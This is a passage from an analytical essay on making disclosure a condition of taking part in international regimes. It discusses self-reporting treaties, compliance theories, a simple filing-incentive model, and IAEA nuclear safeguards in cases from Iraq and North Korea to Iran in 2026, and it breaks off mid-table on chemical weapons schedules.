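# Disclosure as a condition of taking part in international technology regimes

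## What it means to make disclosure a condition of taking part

Most international regulatory agreements depend on their members to report on themselves. A government that joins a treaty on weapons, pollution, trade or human rights usually agrees to tell the other members, every year or every few years, what it holds, has done or plans to do. Often there is no other check. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) cites a survey of 224 arms control agreements, 86 of which had no monitoring more intrusive than self-reporting. Agreements differ in what happens to a member that does not report properly.

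Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, Greece lost the right to trade emission permits for part of 2008 because reviewers did not trust the system behind its emissions reports. Under the later Paris Agreement, late filers get reminders but face no such sanction. Members of the UN Convention against Torture also lose nothing if they fail to report. They owe a first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 members had never filed the first one, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 had a later report overdue. All of these countries were still members. The committee of experts that reads the reports can send reminders and has begun to review some of the non-filers without a report, but it can do little more.

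The Convention against Torture may need penalties like the Kyoto Protocol's, but that depends on whether the threat of losing something makes governments behave better or only improves their reporting.

### Terms and tests

A *declaration* is a formal statement by a state or a firm of what it holds, does or plans, which it files with a regime (a treaty or similar set of rules, together with the bodies that run it). A *seat* is whatever participation brings, whether membership, trading rights, supply, finance, market access or just good standing. Under a *disclosure condition*, a state gets or keeps its seat only if it makes the required declarations. Greece faced a disclosure condition in 2008. Somalia had a legal duty to report, but its seat did not depend on reporting. Regimes usually enforce a condition through *suspension*, a temporary loss of some or all of the seat's benefits that ends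 when the state corrects the fault.

Conditions of entry work differently from conditions of continued membership. Members can wait for an applicant to comply before admitting it, but to enforce a condition on an existing member they must decide to take something away, which may hurt those who trade with it. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a member promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, comes close to a pure entry condition, though it concerns conduct rather than disclosure. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, describes how the Fund pressed members to drop their restrictions before accepting the article. Members were least likely to have restrictions in the year they signed, and about two years later somewhat more of them had restrictions again.

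Peer review and verification are also different kinds of checking. In *peer review*, experts from other member states assess one member's report or system. *Verification* means checking a declaration against evidence that the declarant does not control, such as satellite images or a trading partner's customs records. Peer review can include verification but often doesn't, because examiners who rely on a ministry's files and interviews with its officials see only what the ministry chooses to show them.

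Three tests separate a disclosure condition that works from one that produces paperwork. Do the reports arrive? Are they true? Does conduct change?

Whether members submit their reports is the easiest part of disclosure to measure, and the record is poor. Raustiala (2001), in *Reporting and Review Institutions in 10 Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, found that reporting rates were often under 50 per cent. Fewer than half of the ten agreements had any process for reviewing how members carried them out. In the rest, the treaty's secretariat generally collected the reports and circulated them with little or no analysis. These figures are a quarter of a century old, but low reporting rates and weak review are common.

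A truthful declaration is both *correct*, meaning that what it contains is true, and *complete*, meaning that it leaves out nothing declarable. Some navies made incorrect declarations in the 1920s and 1930s. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. These announcements were *paper filings*, reports that meet the formal requirement but are false, incomplete or unconnected to conduct.

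Conduct is the hardest test to apply, because it requires guessing what the state would have done anyway. Even a real change in conduct may not achieve the regime's aim. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) mentions that the parties to the whaling convention complied fully with its quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

A regime need not pass these tests in order. A government may file a report that hides its failings, see its own citizens contradict it in public, and change its conduct as a result. The theories below differ on how often this happens.

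### Why states fail to report, and what would change it

Chayes and Chayes, both lawyers, think that most states mean to keep their promises. They treat this as an assumption, since nobody could design a count of all treaty obligations kept and broken. They claim that "willful flouting" of a treaty is rare, and that most apparent breaches occur because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money and staff to do what it promised, or the change takes time. They attribute missing reports to low priority at home or a weak bureaucracy, and say that other members treat the lapse as technical where reporting is not central to the bargain. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it controls. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could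 not report fully without technical help. The remedy on this view is help, patience and argument rather than sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

A lack of information explains why a state leaves a form empty much better than why it files a false one. A poor environment ministry may not know how much refrigerant the country imports, but when the Japanese navy misreported the size of its cruiser, it knew the true figure.

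Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is generally good but disagree with Chayes and Chayes about what it shows. In their analogy, a school board member who wants to cut music funding attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, not noticing that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose treaties they can keep without much effort, so one cannot judge a compliance record without knowing the treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

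Deeper treaties need bigger penalties, and Downs and colleagues show why with a model of two countries that would each levy tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. The deeper the agreed cut, the more one side gains by cheating while the other complies, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of retaliation against a cheater are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

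Applied to reporting, the argument implies that a reminder may be enough to secure a declaration that reveals little, but that a declaration exposing something a government values will need to be backed by a penalty. A few arms treaties weaken the argument because they required deep reductions without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet Union, whose behaviour would have been the baseline, no longer exists. That is fair for the treaties of the 1990s but less convincing for the one on intermediate-range missiles, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987.

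A third school looks for enforcement inside the reporting country. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) asks who monitors compliance. Inspectors make both routine and special visits under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. World trade rules are applied only when a member files a complaint, and most human rights bodies do little beyond collecting what governments send them. Dai attributes these differences to whether governments share the interests of the people a breach would hurt, and whether those people can easily detect one. She draws on research on the US Congress, which relies on aggrieved citizens to raise a "fire alarm" instead of patrolling government agencies itself. In other work she argues that such groups can also use domestic politics to enforce a treaty that has no sanctions of its own.

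Creamer and Simmons apply this to self-reporting. They argue that a report gives people at home a fixed occasion to complain, some facts to complain about, and an authoritative standard to measure the government against. Even an evasive report can do this, since other people will point out what is missing.

Melnick (2025) uses a formal model in *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* to argue that publicizing pledges can make them uninformative. Voters in the model do not know whether their leader shares their preferences or serves a special interest. An international body publishes each leader's pledge, and leaders give up nothing by pledging. A leader who serves the special interest therefore copies the pledges of one who shares the voters' preferences. In equilibrium both types make ambitious pledges equally often, so voters learn nothing from them, and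 leaders put in no more effort than they would without the agreement. The result probably applies more to promises than to declarations of fact, because a pledge about 2035 cannot be false in 2025, while an opposition party or a prisoners' group may be able to prove that a statement about last year's arrests is false.

### What the torture reports did

The best evidence for the audience theory comes from the convention already discussed in connection with Somalia's long delay. Creamer and Simmons collected data on 154 of its parties from 1988 to 2014. They counted full cycles, in which the government reports, the committee questions its representatives, and the committee publishes recommendations. Fifty-three states had completed three or more cycles.

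They measured conduct with a score developed by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. It covers abuses including extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and arbitrary detention, and adjusts for changes in standards of accountability over time. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation. The score covers more than torture, and they admit that the size of a change is hard to interpret. They preferred it to the best-known torture index, which they used as a cross-check.

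The statistical difficulty is that things like wealth and democracy affect whether a government goes through review, and a review may later affect some of them in turn. Leave such a factor out of a regression and its influence looks like the effect of the review. Put it in, and the regression may strip out part of what the review itself achieved. Creamer and Simmons handled this in two steps:

- They estimated, for each country and year, the probability of undergoing review, given its income, population, political institutions, transparency, treaty commitments, past rights score, the reporting habits of its region and its own history of reviews.
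- They weighted each observation by the inverse of the probability of the review history the country really had, so that surprising histories counted for more, and then compared rights scores two years after a review.

A single review raised the score by 0.150, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, and indistinguishable from it in some versions of the model. The history of reviews mattered more, as a country that went through one additional cycle scored on average about 0.235 higher than one that did not, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level.

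This effect looks rather large beside the paper's own comparisons, though the paper calls it modest. Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while a new president was purging the leadership of the army and police, and Ukraine's rose by 0.185 in the year after the Orange Revolution. One more round of questions from a UN committee seems unlikely to do as much for prisoners as a change of regime, so the estimate may also reflect something else.

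There is some direct evidence that the mechanism exists. For the 49 cycles between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five "shadow reports", or alternative accounts by outside organisations, for every state report. Most came from groups based in the country. Committee members use them when they question governments, which gives the process some verification that the official report lacks. In fifteen Latin American countries, newspaper coverage of the process jumped in the year of a review. Legislators also took up the recommendations, though slowly. In 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention, and that September the president sent Congress a bill, which did not pass. A group of deputies tried again in 2014, citing the committee, and the law passed in 2016 without an article that would have ruled out amnesties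 and time limits.

The same material also shows the mechanism's limits. Local groups were much more reluctant than international ones to file shadow reports on governments that torture systematically. Autocracies reported about as readily as democracies, but their reports were often whitewash. And since no member of the convention risks losing its membership by failing to report, the study measures what repeated public review can do, not what a disclosure condition would add.

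### The states that were willing anyway

All such comparisons face the objection that the states that join, report and turn up for review may be the ones that already mean to behave well. Von Stein compares this problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing the two groups afterwards isn't a reliable way to measure the drug's effect.

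Von Stein's evidence concerns Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement. Beth Simmons had found that states which accepted it were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments than states which had not, and she attributed the difference to the legal commitment. Von Stein re-examined the timing in Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, but the fall began about four years before they signed. During those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states already bound. Von Stein then built a model that allows for unmeasured influences on both signing and conduct, such as a government's conversion to liberal economics, and found that the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

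A state might also improve its conduct early to have a good reputation when it signs, in which case the prospect of the treaty did change its conduct. Von Stein thinks this unlikely, partly because some states slid back afterwards. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so proof that it screens is not evidence that it fails to constrain. They also object that her estimator rests on strong distributional assumptions and is statistically inconsistent. Their logical point seems right, but anyone who credits a treaty with a state's good conduct still has to show how much of that conduct came before the state signed.

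The torture study handles this problem better than most. The states that never reported started out with better rights scores than the others and were overtaken, which is not what one would expect if only states with good records took part. But the weighting adjusts only for measured influences. A new interior minister might both reform the police and submit the overdue report, and measures of democracy or income would not reflect that. Creamer and Simmons tested how large such a hidden difference would have to be to undermine their result. The finding survives, but a gap of only 0.1 on the rights score would make it no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. That gap is less than half the estimated effect, and a little over half of what Ukraine gained in a year.

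More convincing evidence would come from a regime that changes its rules while its membership stays the same, or from records of what each state was doing before the condition applied.

### A small model of filing

The incentives are easier to see with a little algebra. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real regime.

Suppose a seat is worth V to a state. Honest disclosure costs c, which covers the staff time and also whatever the state loses by revealing things it would rather keep quiet. A paper filing costs k, mostly clerical work. Someone detects a false filing with probability p, and detection costs the state L. A state that files nothing loses the seat. It then has three options:

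- File honestly, for a payoff of V − c.
- File on paper only, for an expected payoff of V − k − pL.
- Stay out, for a payoff of 0.

A state does better by filing honestly than by making a paper filing when V − c > V − k − pL, which simplifies to pL > c − k. The value of the seat, V, cancels because the state gets it under either kind of filing.

If V = L = 100, c = 30 and k = 2, a detected cheat loses the equivalent of the whole seat, and honesty is the better choice only if the chance of detection, p, exceeds 0.28. If p is 0.05, L has to exceed 560, more than five times the value of the seat. Suspension cannot impose a loss that large, since it takes away at most the seat. The table varies the value of the seat and the chance of detection, holding c = 30, k = 2 and L = 100.

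| Value of seat (V) | Chance of detection (p) | Honest filing | Paper filing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | −10 | 13 | Paper filing |
| 100 | 0.05 | 70 | 93 | Paper filing |
| 300 | 0.05 | 270 | 293 | Paper filing |
| 100 | 0.50 | 70 | 48 | Honest filing |
| 20 | 0.50 | −10 | −32 | Stay out |

When detection is weak, any seat worth more than 7 (k + pL = 2 + 5) is enough to induce a filing, but only a paper one, however valuable the seat becomes. The regime would see its reporting rate rise as membership became more attractive, and might well report this as a success. A more valuable seat promotes honesty only if it also increases what a cheat stands to lose. If L rises with V to 300, the chance of detection needed for honest disclosure falls from 0.28 to about 0.09.

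Better detection makes the state whose seat is worth 100 file honestly, but it also drives out the state whose seat is worth 20, because the burden of filing, whether honestly or falsely, now exceeds the value of that seat. The regime loses little if the departing state is a minor trader, but if it is the country with the secret programme, the regime loses the declaration that mattered most.

The three theories differ on which variable to change. Chayes and Chayes would lower c. If technical help brought it down from 30 to 10, a detection rate of 0.08 would be enough at L = 100. Downs and colleagues would raise L. Domestic audiences can raise both p, by exposing what a report left out, and L, by punishing the government for it at the next election.

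Detection also has to be accurate, because suspending people on thin evidence weakens their incentive to report truthfully. If reviewers wrongly accuse honest filers with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)L > c − k, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the required p from 0.28 to 0.38.

The selection problem also arises here. Suppose the state in the last row has a neighbour with little to hide, so that honest disclosure reduces the neighbour's payoff by 5 instead of 30. The neighbour joins and files honestly, for a payoff of 15, while the first state stays away. A researcher comparing the two would find that the member behaves better than the non-member, even though the condition changed neither state's conduct.

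## Nuclear safeguards: declarations checked by inspectors

Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Governments with secret weapons programmes have therefore often been members with a duty to report, and the regime depends on someone finding what they left out of their reports.

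The treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire them and must conclude a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections.

### What a state declares

These agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, which in practice means mostly uranium and plutonium. It then reports as follows:

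1. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, it sends an initial report of all the material that falls under safeguards.
2. For each facility it supplies design information, covering what the plant does, its layout and how material moves through it. The IAEA uses this to divide the plant into accounting zones and to choose where to measure.
3. When material enters or leaves a zone, the state files an inventory change report, due within 30 days of the end of that month.
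4. Usually once a year, the operator measures everything actually present. The state sends in the results as a physical inventory listing, along with a material balance report that reconciles them with the books.

The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) has a standard form for each of the last three reports. The duty has an exception for permitted military uses, so a state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor. Some states plan to do this, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that these states are still discussing the arrangements with the IAEA.

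Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. They also walk through the building to check that it matches the declared design. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved anything. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom one treaty party sends to another.

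The template also protects the state. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors read sensitive designs on its own premises. In routine inspections, inspectors go to agreed points in declared facilities. To look elsewhere, the IAEA must ask for a *special inspection*, which a determined government can refuse if it is willing to face a public dispute.

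### Material unaccounted for

For each accounting zone the inspectors calculate a balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 590 kg left at the end. The balance is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 590 = 10 kg. This is more than the IAEA's *significant quantity* of plutonium, 8 kg, which is the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. But if the plant measures the 8,000 kg passing through it with an error of 1 per cent, the balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 10 kg could therefore be stolen plutonium or measurement error.

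Such a balance can reliably detect only large losses. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, they should react only to a balance above about 132 kg. A state that removed 8 kg a year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6, which in the filing model makes p greater than q by only 0.01. The loss would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm rose to 95 per cent.

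Balancing the plutonium accounts every month helps against a sudden theft, since 1 per cent of a month's throughput is about 7 kg. It helps less against a slow one, because a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month and the errors add up. In 2003, for example, Japanese authorities announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had 206 kg less plutonium than its records implied, a gap that had built up over 25 years. A few months later they recalculated and cut the figure to 59 kg. Nobody seriously suspected Japan of building a bomb, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

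The problem arises only at plants that handle material in bulk, as liquid, powder or gas. Most reactors use fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. At bulk plants, inspectors rely on cameras, seals and their own measuring equipment to make up for gaps in the accounts.

### What the seat is worth

A state gets access to nuclear supply in return for its declarations. Article III.2 of the treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. The safeguards had to cover only the material connected with the sale, so a country outside the treaty could buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one next to it.

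India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules by consensus and leaves each government to apply them. In 1992 the group adopted the *full-scope* rule, under which its members would supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its nuclear activities were under IAEA safeguards. This formally made supply conditional on the state declaring all those activities.

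The rule left India short of reactor fuel. India had too little uranium of its own, and by the mid-2000s its reactors were running well below capacity. It still kept building both reactors and weapons, tested again in 1998 and did not join the treaty. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the suppliers exempted India from the full-scope rule.

In exchange, India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. It also restated its moratorium on testing. Fourteen of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, were to come under inspection. Six of the 14 were already subject to it. The exemption's defenders could fairly say that three decades of denial had not changed India's conduct and that eight more inspected reactors were better than none. The deal did not limit how much weapons material India could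 make, and critics replied that every tonne of imported uranium burned in a civilian reactor freed a tonne of Indian uranium for the military ones, which no inspector visits.

India's exemption weakened the rule as a disclosure condition. India obtained most of the benefits of participation for a partial declaration, after waiting for the suppliers to change their terms. For 2024 the IAEA could conclude only that the items under safeguards in India had stayed in peaceful use, which by design excludes the military programme. However, no other state has since obtained a similar exemption. Pakistan wanted one and didn't get it, though China has continued to build reactors there, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

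The five nuclear-weapon states have lighter duties still. Each has a *voluntary offer agreement*, under which it lists some civilian facilities and the IAEA selects a few to inspect. The state may later withdraw material from safeguards. The practical argument for this is that inspectors looking for the diversion of material to weapons have little to do in a country that makes weapons legally. The offers were originally meant mainly to reassure industrial rivals such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. But the states with the most weapons material therefore declare the smallest share of it, and other members have complained about this for decades.

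### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the declared material matched Iraq's records. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its whole nuclear programme and gave inspectors much wider access than a safeguards agreement does. Member governments also gave them intelligence. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large electromagnets, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July.

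Iraq's declarations had been correct, apart from a few grams of plutonium, but very incomplete. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings off the inspectors' route. The declarations would not have stayed correct for long either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to remove the highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb, but the war interrupted it. France and the Soviet Union had supplied that fuel to Iraq as a member in good standing, so membership had given Iraq material for a weapon as well as a reason to report.

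The IAEA could already request special inspections, but it had never used them to look for an undeclared site. In early 1992 its governing Board confirmed that it could. The Board also asked states to provide design information earlier. Under the old rule, Code 3.1, a state normally had to describe a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could spend years building an enrichment plant without reporting it. Under the *modified Code 3.1*, the state must report the plant once the government decides to build it.

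North Korea was the first test of the new approach. It had joined the treaty in 1985 because Moscow made membership a condition of supplying power reactors, which never arrived. Its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, years after the deadline. In its initial report, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990.

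Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory where the work had taken place and analysed the dust. One of the isotopes in plutonium decays steadily into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations over a number of years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from it. Inspectors could tell from this that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

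American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States persuaded it to stay, and in 1994 offered it fuel oil and two new reactors in return for freezing its plutonium production. That deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, again announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

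Detection worked in North Korea's case, but the penalty failed because the country had its own uranium and reactor and few foreign suppliers to lose, so taking part in the regime was worth little to it. The freeze at the declared plutonium site, which held for eight years, came from a separate agreement that offered it more in return. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, and *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return among the agency's priorities.

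South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and only then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in July 1991. Its initial report that autumn listed a large stock of enriched uranium, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to check that the list was complete. Inspectors went through the enrichment plant's operating records back to the 1970s and estimated how much the plant could have produced from the uranium fed in and the electricity used. Their early estimates did not quite match the declaration. After President de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993, inspectors could interview the people who had made them and visit the test shafts in the Kalahari. They found no sign that the declared stock was incomplete.

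South Africa's government wanted to prove its declaration complete, and doing so still took about two years. The case is poor evidence that a disclosure condition changes conduct, because South Africa disarmed before it declared anything, much as the IMF members in von Stein's study had lifted their payment restrictions before they signed. The prospect of ending its nuclear isolation may have encouraged it to disarm, but so did the end of the Cold War and the Cuban withdrawal from Angola.

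### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's Board approved a model *Additional Protocol* in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had shown that inspectors needed to look beyond declared material. A state that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. It must also report exports of specialised equipment, which the IAEA can compare with what the importing state declares.

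Inspectors can ask to visit any of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also take environmental samples outside the declared locations. They still can't search wherever they like, but a state hiding an enrichment plant must now declare or conceal the staff, suppliers and equipment the plant needs.

South Korea provided an early sign that the protocol's extra questions lead states to disclose more. Its protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, it reported that while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, it had learned that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. The quantity was trivial, but part of it was close to weapons grade, and South Korea had never included the experiment in its ordinary reports.

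The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so states with nothing to hide can adopt it and others can decline. The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes only a small part of nuclear trade conditional on it. Since 2011 the group has asked for a protocol, or a regional equivalent, before its members transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, but ordinary reactor sales require only a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

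What the IAEA can say about a state depends largely on which agreements it has. With a protocol in force and a completed evaluation, it can draw the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. Otherwise it can vouch only for declared material. The IAEA gave these results for 2024:

| Agreement | States | What the IAEA concluded was in peaceful use |
|---|---|---|
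| Comprehensive, with protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material |
| Comprehensive, with protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared material |
| Comprehensive, no protocol | 31 | Declared material |
| Comprehensive, with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | No conclusion |
| Specific items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Items under safeguards |
| Voluntary offer (nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Selected facilities, except material withdrawn as the agreements allow |

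Inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations in 190 states. Xinhua reports a total of 191 states for 2025. The European Union reports that the number of broader conclusions stayed at 75, while the number of states still under evaluation rose to 63. States still under evaluation are not being accused of violations. Ukraine did not get the broader conclusion for 2025 because the war prevents inspectors from reaching some of its nuclear material.

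Reports therefore arrive much more reliably than they do under most treaties. At the end of 2024, only three non-nuclear-weapon members had no comprehensive agreement in force, and two more countries, Guinea and Somalia, brought theirs into force in 2026. A separate, small failure is that 15 states still have outdated protocols. These protocols exempt countries with little or no nuclear material from most of the usual procedures, and in 2005 the Board decided that the original text was a weakness in the system. Twenty years later, the IAEA withholds its conclusion from states that keep the old text, but they apparently face no other consequence.

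### Iran since 2002

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that it was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Iran had not accepted the modified Code 3.1, so it could argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz. It had no such argument for what inspectors found next, including undeclared uranium imports from China and enrichment experiments in a workshop in Tehran.

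Under this pressure Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and began applying it without ratifying it. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it reported the case to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and the IAEA withdrew some of its technical aid. Iran kept enriching uranium, and inspectors had less access than before these penalties.

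A larger reward had more effect on Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it accepted limits on enrichment and applied the protocol again in return for sanctions relief. IAEA reports showed it keeping to the main limits until 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the modified Code 3.1. Iran thus disclosed more and enriched less while it was receiving sanctions relief, and reversed course after losing it. Comparing one state over time gives better evidence than comparing different countries, but the deal limited enrichment directly, so this case cannot show what the declarations achieved by themselves.

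The IAEA concluded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the traces of nuclear material there. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Yet the IAEA must have given Iran a clean conclusion on its declared material for 2024, because the only states that received no conclusion were the 15 with outdated small quantities protocols, and Iran has no such protocol. Both findings could hold because the 2024 conclusion covered only what Iran had declared, while the Board was responding to what Iran had omitted.

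On the day of the Board's vote, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, then cancelled them in November after the Board passed another resolution criticizing it. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026.

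The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60 per cent enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of that isotope, so the stock is enough for ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. By November 2026, inspectors had not seen the stock for 17 months.

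Iran blames the attacks for the disruption of monitoring. In a letter of February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in November that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because declaring a site tells other governments where it is, and a state that expects them to bomb it has a much stronger reason to keep quiet. The strikes made honest disclosure riskier for Iran, and perhaps for any other government that watched them.

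Safety does not fully explain which facilities inspectors could enter. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025, but during the period that the June 2026 report covers, inspectors entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station, which accounts for three of the 13. Bushehr was not obviously safer than the rest, as attacks in spring 2026 had damaged a structure about 350 metres from its reactor. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, argues that Iran allows visits when they suit it. Iran may have allowed access to Bushehr because the plant runs on Russian fuel and may be the only place where Iran still has a supply to protect. A simpler explanation is that a power station has the least to hide, though both may be true.

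Little had changed by late 2026. Seventeen months after Iran declared the Isfahan plant, inspectors still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA was by then asking for "incremental steps" towards access. At the Board meeting of 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", and the agency's director general reported that his inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

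## Chemical and biological weapons: inspected and uninspected declarations

Nuclear safeguards combine declarations, inspections and a condition on supply, so it is hard to tell how much the inspections contribute on their own. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons allow a rough comparison of declarations with and without inspection. Each bans a whole class of weapon and has about 190 members, who are supposed to report on laboratories and factories that could serve peaceful or military purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has only a small support unit in Geneva, which collects members' reports but has no power to check them.

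### What chemical weapons inspectors check

Within 30 days of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect for it, a state must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any factory that has made them since 1946. It must then destroy the weapons while inspectors watch. It must also report every year on part of its civilian chemical industry, because some ingredients of nerve gas are also used in products such as flame retardants.

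The reporting duty depends on the chemical and the quantity. Three lists, called *schedules*, range from chemicals with almost no use except as weapons to ones that industry makes in bulk. Another category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, since many of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

| Category | Examples | A plant must report above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
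|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams, or any amount for work on protection against weapons | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating drug), thiodiglycol (used in inks and mustard gas) | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
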